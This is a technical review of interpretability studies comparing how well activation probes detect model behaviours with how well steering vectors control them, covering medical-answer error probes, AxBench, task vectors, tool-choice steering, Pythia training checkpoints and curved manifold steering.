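*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) used MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 10,178 training questions ten times, writing out its reasoning. Liu labelled a wrong attempt "overthinking" if it was longer than 200 tokens and the model got the same question right in at least six of the ten attempts. More than 99% of wrong attempts were that long, so in practice the label means an occasional failure on a question the model can usually answer. About 31% of wrong attempts received this label.

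A probe on the last token of each finished attempt distinguished overthinking from other kinds of error with 71.6% accuracy. This is only modestly better than always guessing "other", which would be right 66.7% of the time. The probe correctly classified 90% of the other errors but only 34% of the overthinking ones.

Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each class, which corrects for unequal class sizes. Guessing would score 50%. The paper's abstract gives a balanced accuracy of 71.6%, but the main text gives 62.3%. The lower figure is correct, since the accuracies on the two classes, 90% and 34%, average 62%. The AUROC was 0.672.

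The mistake also affects a comparison Liu uses to argue that the signal arises while the model is writing. A probe at the end of the question, before any reasoning, had a balanced accuracy of 54.4%. The paper compares this with 71.6%, a gap of 17 points, but the like-for-like gap is 8 points. The conclusion still seems right, since the probe before the reasoning did little better than guessing.

A different probe, more relevant to steering, separated overthinking errors from correct attempts at the same questions. It reached 81.5% accuracy at layer 17.

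### Steering the reasoning

Liu tested 29 settings for steering Llama on 1,273 new questions. Most added a vector to the activations throughout the response, using either the difference in means from wrong to correct attempts or the weights of a probe. The settings differed in layer, strength and number of directions. At a typical strength of 1.5, the added vector was about 17% as long as the activation. The table shows the main results and two interventions that were not among the 29.

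| Intervention | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Vector for the detected type of error | −0.2 | No |
| Direction shared by all types of error | −12.1 | Yes |
| Probe for overthinking against correct, strength 1.5 | +1.5 | No |
| Same probe, strength 3 | −3.8 | Yes |
| Best of the 29 settings | +1.8 | No |
| Erasing the overthinking direction | −3.6 | Yes |
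| Learned non-linear change | +2.8 | Yes |

None of the 29 settings reliably improved accuracy. The abstract describes all of them as having roughly no effect, but seven did measurable harm.

The interventions were strong enough to change 38% to 56% of the answers in three settings that Liu examined more closely. The vector for the detected type of error corrected 32% of the wrong answers but made 17% of the right ones wrong. Since about 65% of answers were right to begin with, the corrections and the new errors each amounted to about 11% of all answers, and overall accuracy barely changed.

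To check that the code worked, Liu built a refusal direction in the same way and steered the model on 50 borderline requests. The model refused 4 without steering and 9 with the strongest push towards refusal. Pushing the other way had no clear effect. The control shows that the added vectors influenced the model, but the effect was far weaker than the one Arditi and colleagues found, so it is only a basic check.

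The experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. The 95% interval for a single setting extended about 2.6 points either way. Majority voting, which fixes most overthinking errors, raised accuracy by 7.4 points on these questions. A steering method that fixed a quarter of those errors and caused no others would add about 2 points, which one test could not distinguish from zero. Liu argues that 29 such results together rule out a benefit of 2.5 points, but the settings used the same questions and closely related vectors, so they are not independent tests.

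The results rule out large gains from these methods. Nine settings on Qwen2.5-7B changed accuracy by −0.9 to +0.8 points. On 300 science and mathematics questions, the vector for the detected type of error had no effect on Llama's accuracy, and the shared direction lowered it by 7 points.

Liu also tried using the probe to decide when to steer, as Ji and colleagues did with their measure of doubt. This method steered the model only at tokens where the probe gave it a low chance of being correct. On 300 questions, the four versions of the method changed accuracy by −3.0 to +2.7 points, and none of these changes was distinguishable from zero. The probe was trained on the last token of finished answers. When applied in the middle of the reasoning, it rated 93% of tokens as more likely wrong than right, so it triggered steering almost everywhere.

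### Entanglement and its rival

Erasing the overthinking direction at layer 16 corrected 131 wrong answers but made 177 correct answers wrong. This damage was specific to the direction. On a subset of 300 questions, erasing it lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, while erasing any one of ten random directions changed accuracy by +0.3 points on average and −2.0 at worst. Llama evidently uses something along this direction to answer questions.

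Liu's preferred explanation is entanglement, meaning that the error signal shares its direction with computation the model needs. Suppose the score along a direction is the weight the model gives to a test result, plus 1 if the reasoning has gone wrong. Later layers use only this sum. A probe can detect the extra 1 on average, even though the weight varies from question to question. But subtracting 1 from every score lowers the weight on questions where the reasoning was fine, and erasing the direction removes the weight altogether.

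On the rival account, which Liu says fits the data equally well, the model needs the direction to reason correctly. The score in the example would then be only the weight given to the test result, and that weight would tend to be too high in failed attempts. A probe would still predict errors, and erasing the direction would still do harm. But if a separate error signal exists, a more selective intervention might remove it without changing the weight. Otherwise, correcting an answer requires working out the right weight for that question, which is close to solving it.

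The main geometric evidence for entanglement is weaker than the erasure result. Liu computed one vector for each of three types of error, averaged them, and measured the fraction of each vector's squared length that was perpendicular to the average. This fraction was 0.119 for overthinking, so 88% of that vector's squared length lay along the average. It was 0.999 for the refusal direction. Liu suggests that a high fraction might indicate that a direction is suitable for steering.

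The low figure follows mostly from how the vectors were built. Each points from wrong attempts to correct ones, so they should all be similar. If three vectors have cosines of 0.82 with one another, which was the average here, each has a perpendicular share of

1 − (1 + 2 × 0.82)/3 = 0.12

This overlap is between kinds of error and doesn't show that the vectors overlap with useful computation. Almost any unrelated direction, including a random one, would score close to 1, so the 0.999 score for refusal doesn't explain why refusal is easier to steer.

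This account also leaves part of the steering results unexplained. A typical error vector has 88% of its squared length along the shared direction, so its cosine with that direction is about 0.94. But at the same nominal strength, steering with the shared direction lowered accuracy by 12.1 points, while steering with the individual vectors had no net effect. If the problem were entanglement with useful computation, both should have been harmful.

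The learned non-linear change offers some support for the idea that a more selective intervention can help. Liu trained a small network f to compute a different push for each activation:

h' = h + f(h)

The steering method was trained to move overthinking activations towards the average correct activation while leaving correct activations nearly unchanged. Steering corrected 140 answers and made 104 correct ones wrong, raising accuracy from 66.8% to 69.7%. The gain was statistically significant (p = 0.025), but unsteered accuracy ranged from 64.0% to 67.4% between runs, so the result needs repeating.

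The network halved the distance between the average overthinking activation and the average correct one, but most wrong answers stayed wrong. Making an activation resemble those from correct attempts does not reproduce the reasoning behind the correct answers. The result fits both accounts, because a push that depends on the activation could either avoid the useful computation or adjust it for each question.

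### Withholding the least reliable answers

The same kind of measurement was more useful for deciding which answers to withhold. Liu trained a probe at layer 21 to separate correct from incorrect attempts, and applied it after the model had finished answering. Its AUROC was 0.716 on held-out attempts from the training questions and 0.610 on the 1,273 test questions. The drop was probably in part because the model sampled its test answers much less randomly. Entropy, the best score based on token probabilities, reached 0.569.

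If the system gave only the 60% of answers that the probe rated most reliable, its accuracy would be 72.3%, 5.5 points higher than if it gave every answer.

| | Correct | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving every answer | 668 | 332 | 0 |
| Giving the 60% rated most reliable | 434 | 166 | 400 |

The probe therefore prevented half of the errors, but 234 of the 400 answers it withheld were correct. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, withholding lowers the total from 336 points to 268. Withholding becomes worthwhile when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.4 times the reward for a correct one, as it often would be in medicine. Unlike steering, withholding cannot turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

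Asking the model for its confidence gave an AUROC of 0.635, slightly higher than the probe's. But changing the prompt to ask for it lowered accuracy by 5.7 points, while using the probe does not change the model's answers.

Majority voting worked better than either but took more computation. The model answers each question ten times, and the system gives the most common answer. Its accuracy was 72.7% on all the test questions, about the same as the probe's on the 60% it let through. An error in the training data was labeled as overthinking only if the model was right in at least six of ten attempts, so majority voting corrects all of these errors by definition. The definition doesn't guarantee the 7.4-point gain on the test questions, so that gain is evidence that voting helps.

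The probe can also be used to choose among several attempts at a question. With three attempts, picking the one with the highest probe score gave an accuracy of 70.6%, compared with 69.2% for majority voting, a difference that could be due to chance. With ten attempts, majority voting was ahead by 2 points.

Basu and colleagues likewise suggest using their hazard probe as a separate monitor that sends cases to a person for review, but they did not test this. A useful trial would take all its cases from real messages, include many more than 12 hazards, and compare the probe with a classifier that uses only the text.

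## How often detection and control go together

Experiments on one behaviour at a time can't show how common the gap between detection and control is, because researchers tend to write up striking cases. A few studies have scored many concepts or tasks on both detection and control, but their results differ, largely because they define detection differently.

### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison. It uses 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from a public list of labels for sparse autoencoder features. It tests each method on the chat versions of Gemma 2-2B and Gemma 2-9B, at two layers in each model.

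For every concept, the researchers collected 72 texts that contained it and 72 that didn't, and most methods used these to find a direction. The detection test measured AUROC on new texts, including some that used a related word in a different sense. In the steering test, the model followed ten general instructions while the researchers added the direction to its activations. Another language model, acting as a judge, then rated each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

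score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a single 0 makes the score 0. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths, chose the one that scored best on five instructions, and reported its score on the other five. The table gives averages over both models.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
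| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both aims | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Vector trained only to steer | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Main axis of differences between texts (LAT) | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Main axis of variation within the concept's texts (PCA) | 0.652 | 0.105 |

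The probe and the difference in means detected concepts equally well, but the difference in means had more than twice the probe's steering score. Across the eight methods other than prompting, the rank correlation between detection and steering scores is 0.29, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few methods. Choosing autoencoder features by their AUROC greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering.

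Detection was also easy. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.914 without using the model, so a high detection score here is weak evidence about what the model represents.

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, came closest to doing both jobs with one direction w. During training, it scores every token's activation and uses the scores to set the size of the push:

score = max(0, h·w)

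h' = h + (average of the k highest scores) × w

Training adjusts w so that steering with it makes texts about the concept more probable, while a penalty keeps the remaining scores low. The same direction therefore has to be active on the concept and produce it. The vector trained only to steer came last, but it was also the only one whose length was unconstrained, so the benchmark's range of steering strengths may have suited it badly.

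### What later work has changed

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated sparse autoencoders because the public feature labels were poor. They relabelled features in Gemma 2-9B by comparing each feature's activity on Stack Exchange posts with users' tags for those posts, such as "baseball". On several forums, the best-matching features steered about as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that scored about 0.6 on this model in AxBench, though prompting was still better. They also checked each feature's effect on the output when selecting features, but dropping that check made only a modest difference. Features chosen only because they detected a topic usually controlled it too.

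AxBench found no such benefit from choosing features by detection, probably because it fixed the concept first and took the best feature available. Jørgensen and Hansen instead kept up to 50 of the best matches between features and tags and discarded the rest. Their result suggests that features that match a tag very closely tend to be causal, but a researcher who needs a particular concept may not find such a feature. The tags were probably also easier targets, since prompting scored higher on them too. Jørgensen and Hansen also found that the judge model gave a concept rating of 0 to some replies that clearly matched the topic, so some steering scores may be too low.

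Other researchers have chosen features partly by their effect on the output. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) selected features by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token, which raised steering scores in all three models tested. *From Input to Output* (2026) filtered features using both what activates them and what they change. On 500 AxBench pairs in Gemma 2-2B, this raised the steering score by 23% compared with no filter, averaged over runs that kept different shares of the pairs. Filtering by output effects alone lowered the score by about 6%. The unfiltered score was only 0.140, so even the improved score is far below that of prompting.

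### Intervention as a yardstick

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, treat intervention as a fundamental goal of interpretability and judge methods by it. In their framework, a method turns an activation into scores for features that people can understand. The researcher raises one score, the method converts the scores back into an activation, and the model continues from there. This allows very different methods to be compared on the same scale, including the logit lens, whose features are words because it applies the unembedding to a middle layer.

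The researchers report both intervention success, which is how often the output contains what they asked for, and coherence, which is a judge model's rating of whether the text is still grammatical and relevant. Stronger interventions usually raise success until the text breaks down into repetition.

One study tested ten simple topics, such as coffee and yoga, on 210 open-ended prompts and four models with up to 8 billion parameters. Every probe classified its test sentences with 100% accuracy, but steering with probes took much larger changes to the activations than steering with the logit lens. While the output stayed close to normal coherence, steering succeeded about 50% of the time with the logit lens and about 60% with the tuned lens, a version with a learned correction. Asking the model to mention the topic gave a better combination of success and coherence than any of these methods.

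There is a good argument for judging methods by intervention. Calling a feature "references to coffee" implies that raising it will make the model mention coffee, and an intervention can prove the label wrong. Bhalla and colleagues found that some features with this label were really about beans and only sometimes produced mentions of coffee. A detection test on texts about coffee could easily miss this error. The word-counting result from AxBench also shows that a method can detect a concept almost perfectly while revealing nothing about the model. If the purpose of understanding a model is to make it safer, a method must eventually help people change the model's behaviour.

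But intervention success can also be misleading. In these experiments, a reply counted as a success if it contained the target word. That test accounts for part of the logit lens's advantage, because its direction for "yoga" comes from that word's row in the unembedding matrix. Prompting is the best way to control these models, but it involves no understanding of their activations. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla broke down steering vectors for 950 concepts into sparse autoencoder features. The feature that matched the concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, and the vectors with the largest effects were nearly perpendicular to it. Poor feature labels could explain some of this, but successful steering doesn't require finding the feature a researcher would have picked.

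A monitor has to predict well on the cases it will meet, but it doesn't have to control the model's behaviour. In AxBench, labelled autoencoder features scored higher than linear probes on steering (0.165 against 0.098) but lower on detection (AUROC 0.695 against 0.940), so an engineer who chose a monitor by its steering score would pick the worse detector. The medical probe was useful for deciding which answers to withhold, although steering hardly improved the answers. Intervention becomes necessary when someone claims that the model uses what the monitor detects.

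### Task vectors and answers that cannot be decoded

Control can also work where detection fails. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied task vectors, which make a model perform a task without the usual instructions or examples. Nadaf built each vector by taking the mean activation on 15 prompts with worked examples, such as countries followed by their capitals, and subtracting the mean on 15 prompts without examples. Adding the vector to the model's activations on a prompt without examples often makes the model do the task.

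The study covered 12 tasks, including antonyms, plurals and capital cities, in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It counted steering as successful if accuracy exceeded 10%. It counted an answer as decodable if the logit lens, applied to the unsteered model at its best layer, ranked the correct word in the top ten more than 10% of the time.

| | Steering worked | Steering failed |
|---|---|---|
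| Answer decodable | 58 | 3 |
| Answer not decodable | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf had expected the opposite imbalance, with more cases in which the model held the answer but the vector failed to bring it out. The 10% threshold is low, so the 58 joint successes include some weak ones. The paper also states that steering accuracy matched or exceeded decoding accuracy for every task and model. This conflicts with the three cases in which only decoding passed the threshold, unless the two measures differ.

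The most striking gap between control and detection is for capital cities in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Steering at layer 4 reached 88% accuracy, while the logit lens never exceeded 5.6% at any layer, or 7.8% after steering. These figures are hard to reconcile because the logit lens at the last layer gives essentially the model's own next-token prediction, so it should score high there if the model names the right capital 88% of the time. The answer may have come a few tokens later, since steering counted as correct if the capital appeared anywhere in a short output. Or the evaluation may have checked the lens against the wrong token, such as a city name without the space before it. Either way, this case is poor evidence that the logit lens could not detect the answer.

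### How the result depends on the decoder

Nadaf tried stronger decoders. The tuned lens closed only one of 14 gaps. A two-layer neural network, trained to predict the answer from activations, closed five of the ten in the table. For identifying a word's first letter in the chat version of Gemma 2-9B, top-ten accuracy was 8% with the logit lens and 91% with the network.

A powerful decoder can succeed without finding relevant information in the activations, so Nadaf trained a second decoder on shuffled answers and required the original to beat it by at least 5 percentage points. Decoding the colours of objects failed this check. The original decoder put the right colour in its top ten 82% to 88% of the time, but the one trained on shuffled answers did at least as well, because ten guesses cover most common colours.

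Three of the five remaining gaps are colour tasks, for which the check shows that top-ten accuracy is a useless measure, not that the activations lack the answer. The other two are first letters in the base Llama and synonyms in the chat version of Mistral, and a better decoder might close those as well.

The decoder also had a harder task than the detectors in AxBench, which only had to classify whether a text contained a concept. Nadaf's decoder had to recover the exact answer from a model that had not yet received the task vector. A fairer comparison would use a probe trained to detect whether the model is performing the capital-city task. Such a probe would probably do well, since the task vector is a difference between activations with and without examples of the task.

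The choice of detection method largely explains why detection sometimes succeeds where steering fails and sometimes fails where steering succeeds. A trained probe often detects what steering can't control, because it can use any clue in thousands of dimensions, including clues that later layers don't use. The logit lens can use only what already has the form of an output word, so it often fails where steering succeeds. No single figure, including 10 in 72, is the general rate at which one succeeds and the other fails.

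### Predicting steerability in advance

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, turned the logit lens's limitation into a forecast. The Linear Accessibility Profile records, at each layer, how often the lens's top word is the correct answer. Two further measures help explain failures: whether a small trained network can recover the answer, and how sensitive the output is to random pushes. Billa distinguishes three situations:

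- If neither the network nor the lens recovers the answer, there is nothing yet to steer.
- If only the network does, the information is present but not in a form the output can use, and difference-in-means steering should fail.
- If the lens does, steering should work.

Billa compared detection and control for 24 concepts, each with two possible answers, in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. A concept's peak lens accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with how much steering could raise the probability of the target word. The accuracy of trained probes did not predict the effect of steering in this way. In Gemma 2-2B, a probe was over 93% accurate at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect.

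The correlation is partly a floor effect, because concepts that the lens cannot recover at all also show no steering effect. Among concepts with a peak accuracy above 10%, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models but stayed at 0.84 or more in three others. Before Billa balanced the concepts for number of answers and prompt format, it was only 0.18. Selecting a layer from the profile also gave the best layer, or one nearly as good, for four of five broader topics. For geography, it gave layer 25, where steering had 0.1% of the effect it had at layer 22.

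Individual concepts can also be exceptions. For gender, the lens was 50% accurate, but steering raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012. Billa attributes the small increase to a starting probability of about 0.4, although that left room for a much larger one.

The profile would have been misleading for task vectors, which often work best at early layers where the lens recovers nothing. One possible explanation is that the two methods add different kinds of vector. Billa's vector is the difference between prompts with one answer, such as "Spanish", and prompts with other answers. It works at late layers, where the unembedding can turn it directly into a word. A task vector is closer to an instruction and needs later layers to carry it out. This explanation fits both sets of results, but nobody has tested both kinds of vector on the same tasks and models. Until someone does, the profile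 is a quick screen only for steering towards a particular word.

### Choosing between tools

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, used the same average activations for detection and control. Their models had to choose a software tool, such as one for checking the weather or sending an email. For each tool, they averaged the activations at the last prompt token over two or three example requests. They identified the tool a new request needs by finding the average with the highest cosine similarity to the request's activations. They steered the model from one tool to another by adding 0.7 times the difference between the two tools' averages.

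On a list of 15 invented tools, steering switched the model to the chosen tool in 56% to 78% of 210 pairs, across eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. Without steering, the models named that tool at most 1% of the time, and steering with random vectors switched the choice in at most three pairs.

Much of the shortfall came from the tools' names. Steering at the last layer affects only the first token, and four of the names began with "get". After writing "get", the model completes the original name because the original request is still in its context. Steering therefore could not switch the tool in 45 of the 210 pairs. The models switched tools in 72% to 99% of the remaining pairs.

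At the last layer, steering did little more than promote the first token of the tool's name. The researchers compared the difference in averages with a direction built only from the unembedding rows for the names. The name-based direction did at least as well near the last layer, but the difference in averages did better in the middle layers of all three models tested. When they removed the part of the difference that overlapped with the names, 92% to 100% of the switches remained in those middle layers, and almost none remained at the last. The averages therefore capture something about the choice of tool before the model turns it into a word.

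The evidence for measurement is weaker. The researchers flagged a call as risky when the request was almost equally close to two tool averages. On a standard benchmark, this predicted wrong calls with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.79 in three models. But nearly all the errors came from lists in which at least two tools had example requests, and knowing only whether a list was of this kind gave an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75. Within those lists, the AUROC was 0.51 to 0.63, and each model made only 10 to 19 errors in total. Comparing the probabilities of the tools' full names did better, at 0.84 to 0.89, but took more computation.

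Accuracy also fell in every model when Wu and colleagues used the measurement to correct calls, replacing the tool in the riskiest ones with the tool whose average was closest. A sentence encoder that saw only the request could identify the right tool about as well as the activations could. The averages work well for redirecting a call, but there is little evidence yet that they can predict the model's mistakes.

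### Readable before causal

A direction might also become readable at one point in training and causal at another. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, looked for this in Pythia, a family of models whose developers released copies saved throughout training. Xun used six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points between steps 1,000 and 143,000.

At each point, Xun trained a linear probe on four kinds of simple task and measured how well the model's own output separated the answers. Xun then added the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, to the activations and measured how much this changed the correct answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer. The z-score compares this change with the effect of random directions of the same length, and Xun counted values between −2 and 2 as no effect.

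The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every model from step 1,000 onwards. Steering had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step. The table shows results for the largest model.

| Training step | AUROC of the model's own output | Steering effect (z) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.524 | −0.12 |
| 2,000 | 0.512 | −2.43 |
| 4,000 | 0.632 | +0.63 |
| 8,000 | 0.561 | +2.49 |
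| 16,000 | 0.662 | −0.31 |
| 32,000 | 0.752 | +1.04 |
| 64,000 | 0.815 | −0.06 |
| 143,000 | 0.909 | −0.56 |

The only positive effect in the study appeared at step 8,000 and was gone by the next checkpoint. With 48 tests, about two would fall outside the −2 to 2 range by chance, so this one means little. The other four results outside that range were negative, and all came in the first 2,000 steps. Chance is a less likely explanation for those, because only 12 of the 48 tests were that early.

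Xun concludes that probes can be used for detection long before their directions can be used for steering. The experiment supports this only for steering with probe directions, which were among the worst for steering in AxBench, even in fully trained models. Xun did not compare them with differences in means.

The fixed length of the push is another problem. In the largest model, the typical size of the activation along the probe's direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16 during training, so a push of length 1 was about 26 times the typical size at the start and less than half of it at the end. The early pushes may have backfired because they were far too large, and the late ones may have been too small. Xun reports that the effect stayed flat at all the strengths tested, but scaling the push to the typical size would allow a fairer comparison across training. A repeat on two OLMo-2 models showed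 the same pattern more weakly.

The probes may also have relied on little more than the wording of the prompts, which would explain near-perfect scores from models that could barely do the tasks. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, checked for this in Pythia with a grammar task. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model must prefer "are" to "is". By training step 512, a probe on the 6.9-billion-parameter model's final activations classified the subject as singular or plural almost perfectly, while the model's verb choice was still at chance. A probe given only the prompt's tokens also stayed near chance, so the activations contained information that was not readily available from the words alone.

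The delay arises partly because the unembedding has to learn too. In Pythia, the unembedding changed most between about steps 512 and 1,600, within roughly the first 1% of training. To test its effect on the delay, He and colleagues trained small models that differed only in how fast the unembedding learned. The gap between what a probe could predict and what the model expressed closed by step 2,048 in the model with the slowest-learning unembedding, and by step 1,024 in the others.

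An unembedding that learns slowly can explain why information is readable before a model acts on it early in training, but not why Xun's pushes along the probe's direction still had no effect at step 143,000. By then, the largest model could express the answer, since its own output separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.909. So either the probe's direction was the wrong one to push along or the push was too small.

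## Steering along the measured shape of a concept

Most of the steering experiments so far pushed activations in a straight line. This suits concepts that vary along one direction, but some concepts have a curved shape in activation space. Researchers can measure that shape first and then steer along it.

### A circle of weekdays

Suppose the average activations for the seven days of the week lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Moving an activation from Monday to Thursday along the circle takes it past Tuesday and Wednesday. Steering with the difference in means moves it in a straight line across the circle. Halfway along that line, the activation is only 0.22 from the centre, in a region where natural activations are rare. It is 0.81 from both Tuesday and Wednesday and 1.22 from Saturday, the farthest day. The halfway point on the circle is 0.45 from both Tuesday and Wednesday and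 2 from Saturday, so it indicates the day much more clearly.

If later layers favour the day whose position has the highest dot product with the activation, they favour each day for the following share of the path.

| Day | Along the circle | Straight across |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 17% | 36% |
| Tuesday | 33% | 14% |
| Wednesday | 33% | 14% |
| Thursday | 17% | 36% |

The straight path still goes through the days in order, but it passes quickly through the middle ones, where the signal is weakest. If anything else in the activation also affects the answer, the output may jump from Monday to Thursday without ever being Tuesday or Wednesday.

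### Fitting one curve to activations and another to outputs

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (a manifold is a smooth curve or surface), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model simple questions about weekdays ("What day is four days after Monday?"), months, letters and people's ages, and recorded the layer 28 activation at the last token.

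To fit the activation curve, the researchers kept the 64 directions in which the activations varied most and averaged the activations of all questions with the same answer. They then drew a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces, exactly through these averages. The curve is a closed loop for days and months and is open for letters and ages.

They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities, with one entry for each possible answer and one for all other tokens. To measure how far apart two sets of probabilities p and q are, they used the Hellinger distance:

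d(p, q) = |√p − √q| / √2

For example, the distributions (0.64, 0.36) and (0.36, 0.64) have square roots (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), so their distance is 0.2. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for letters and ages. Straight-line distances between activations matched the output curve less well, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.89. Part of this contrast would be expected even if the two curves were unrelated. If neighbouring answers are about equally far apart, the distance along any curve that passes through them in order is roughly proportional to the number of steps, so any two such curves will agree closely. The interventions are therefore better evidence than these correlations.

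### Curved against straight steering

Each path runs from the average activation for one answer, h₀, to the average for another, h₁, as t goes from 0 to 1:

straight path = (1 − t)h₀ + th₁

curved path = s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁)

Here u₀ and u₁ are the two answers' positions along the curve, and the function s turns a position into an activation. On the weekday circle, Monday is at 0 degrees and Thursday at 154, so the halfway position is 77 degrees and s gives the point on the circle at that angle.

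The researchers intervened at 50 points along each path, using 16 prompts. Probability moved steadily from each answer to the next with curved steering, but jumped between answers that aren't neighbours with straight steering. Near the middle of the straight paths, unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any single answer. In the weekday example from Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, some of the predicted tokens weren't days of the week.

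The researchers scored each path by computing −log Σ√(pq) between the output at each of its 50 points and the nearest point on the output curve, then adding up the results. A lower total means the outputs look more like the model's normal ones.

| Task | Straight steering | Curved steering |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

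Curved steering was better by a factor of 2.8 on average, but the absolute gain varied a lot between tasks. Straight steering averaged 0.27 per point on ages but only 0.02 on weekdays, so most of its weekday outputs were already close to natural ones. For comparison, the two example distributions above would score 0.04 at a single point.

The comparison also isn't fully matched, because straight steering replaced the entire activation, while curved steering changed only its 64 main components. Replacing the entire activation removed whatever it contained about the particular prompt, which may explain some of curved steering's advantage. A straight path through the same 64 components would have been a fairer baseline.

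Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, starting from the straight line and without using the activation curve. For weekdays, the activations they found matched the activation curve much better than the straight line did (R² of 0.77 against 0.42, where 1 is a perfect match). The other tasks showed the same pattern, but their searches included a small penalty for activations whose length differed from that of the endpoints. A straight line through a circle passes close to the centre, where vectors are short, so the penalty alone could have pushed the path outwards. The weekday search had no such penalty, so it provides the clearest evidence that the curve matters to the model's later computation.

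The method also extends to surfaces. In one experiment, Llama read a long random walk over words that the researchers had arranged on a hidden 5 × 5 grid. Steering along the fitted surface moved the model's predictions horizontally on the grid without moving them vertically, and vice versa.

Another experiment used a small video model that predicts the position of a car on a hill. Halfway along the straight path, the predicted image showed a blurred car, while on the curved path the car moved smoothly. The numerical results are less informative than the images because the researchers computed the "output" probabilities from distances between activations, so the activation and output curves were bound to correspond.

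### A curve for an estimate and its spread

The weekday circle also changes with uncertainty. Wurgaft and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B add larger numbers of days, which made its answers less certain. The averages for each difficulty level formed a separate circle, and the circles stacked into a rough cylinder. At the three easiest levels, steering around the circle kept the days in order, and the outputs had higher entropy at each harder level.

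Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied the link between geometry and uncertainty more directly in *The Shape of Beliefs*. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, such as one with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched the true distribution, so the researchers could read the model's estimates of the mean and standard deviation from its output and compare them with its activations.

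The activations traced one curve as the mean varied from 300 to 700 with the spread fixed, and another, roughly perpendicular to the first, as the spread varied from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed. The spread is a form of output uncertainty, since doubling it adds one bit of entropy. It also responds to surprise. When the mean jumped from 300 to 700 partway through a list, the model quickly adjusted its estimate of the mean, but its spread widened and took about 300 tokens to recover.

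For the steering test, the researchers tried to move the model's estimate from 300 to 500 without changing the spread. Adding half the difference between the mean activations for 300 and 700 moved the estimate but made the spread much too wide. Moving along the fitted curve kept the spread close to 100. Someone who steered in a straight line would have changed the model's uncertainty while intending to change only its estimate.

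The widening isn't inevitable. At the last layer, if we ignore the final rescaling, an activation halfway between two others gives every token the average of its scores under those two. Suppose the two original distributions are normal, with means of 300 and 700 and a standard deviation of 100. A number's score relative to the peak is then −(distance/100)²/2. The score for 500 is −2 under both distributions, so its average is −2. The score for 300 is 0 under one and −8 under the other, so its average is −4. The averaged score for 500 is therefore 2 higher than the one for 300, as it should be in a distribution with a mean of 500 and the original spread.

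But suppose the model never gives a number a score more than 6 below the peak, because training does little to make it distinguish between very unlikely numbers. Then the average score for 300 is −3, its gap to 500 shrinks to 1, and the distribution is wider. This is only a possible explanation, but if it is right, straight steering fails because of how the model scores extreme cases, and short steps should be safer than long ones.

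The same experiments add to the evidence that measuring and steering need different directions. A set of linear probes identified, with 87% to 99% accuracy depending on the layer, which of nine means the model had inferred. However, a probe trained to separate two neighbouring means worked only for nearby values. Steering along the difference between the probe directions for 700 and 300 also widened the spread. A path built from all nine probes held the spread steady, but only while the mean was between about 300 and 500. Sarfati and colleagues distinguish the curve on which the activations lie from the directions that best separate them, and neither determines the other.

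They also tried to predict the activation for any combination of mean and spread by adding the change along one curve to the change along the other. The predictions did not match the real activations. To control both quantities at once, a researcher would therefore have to measure many combinations, and the number of combinations grows with the number of quantities.

### Whether a prompt could produce a steered activation

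Curved steering aims to keep activations natural. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) argue in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that steering almost always results in activations that no prompt can produce exactly, so they are not natural in a strict sense.

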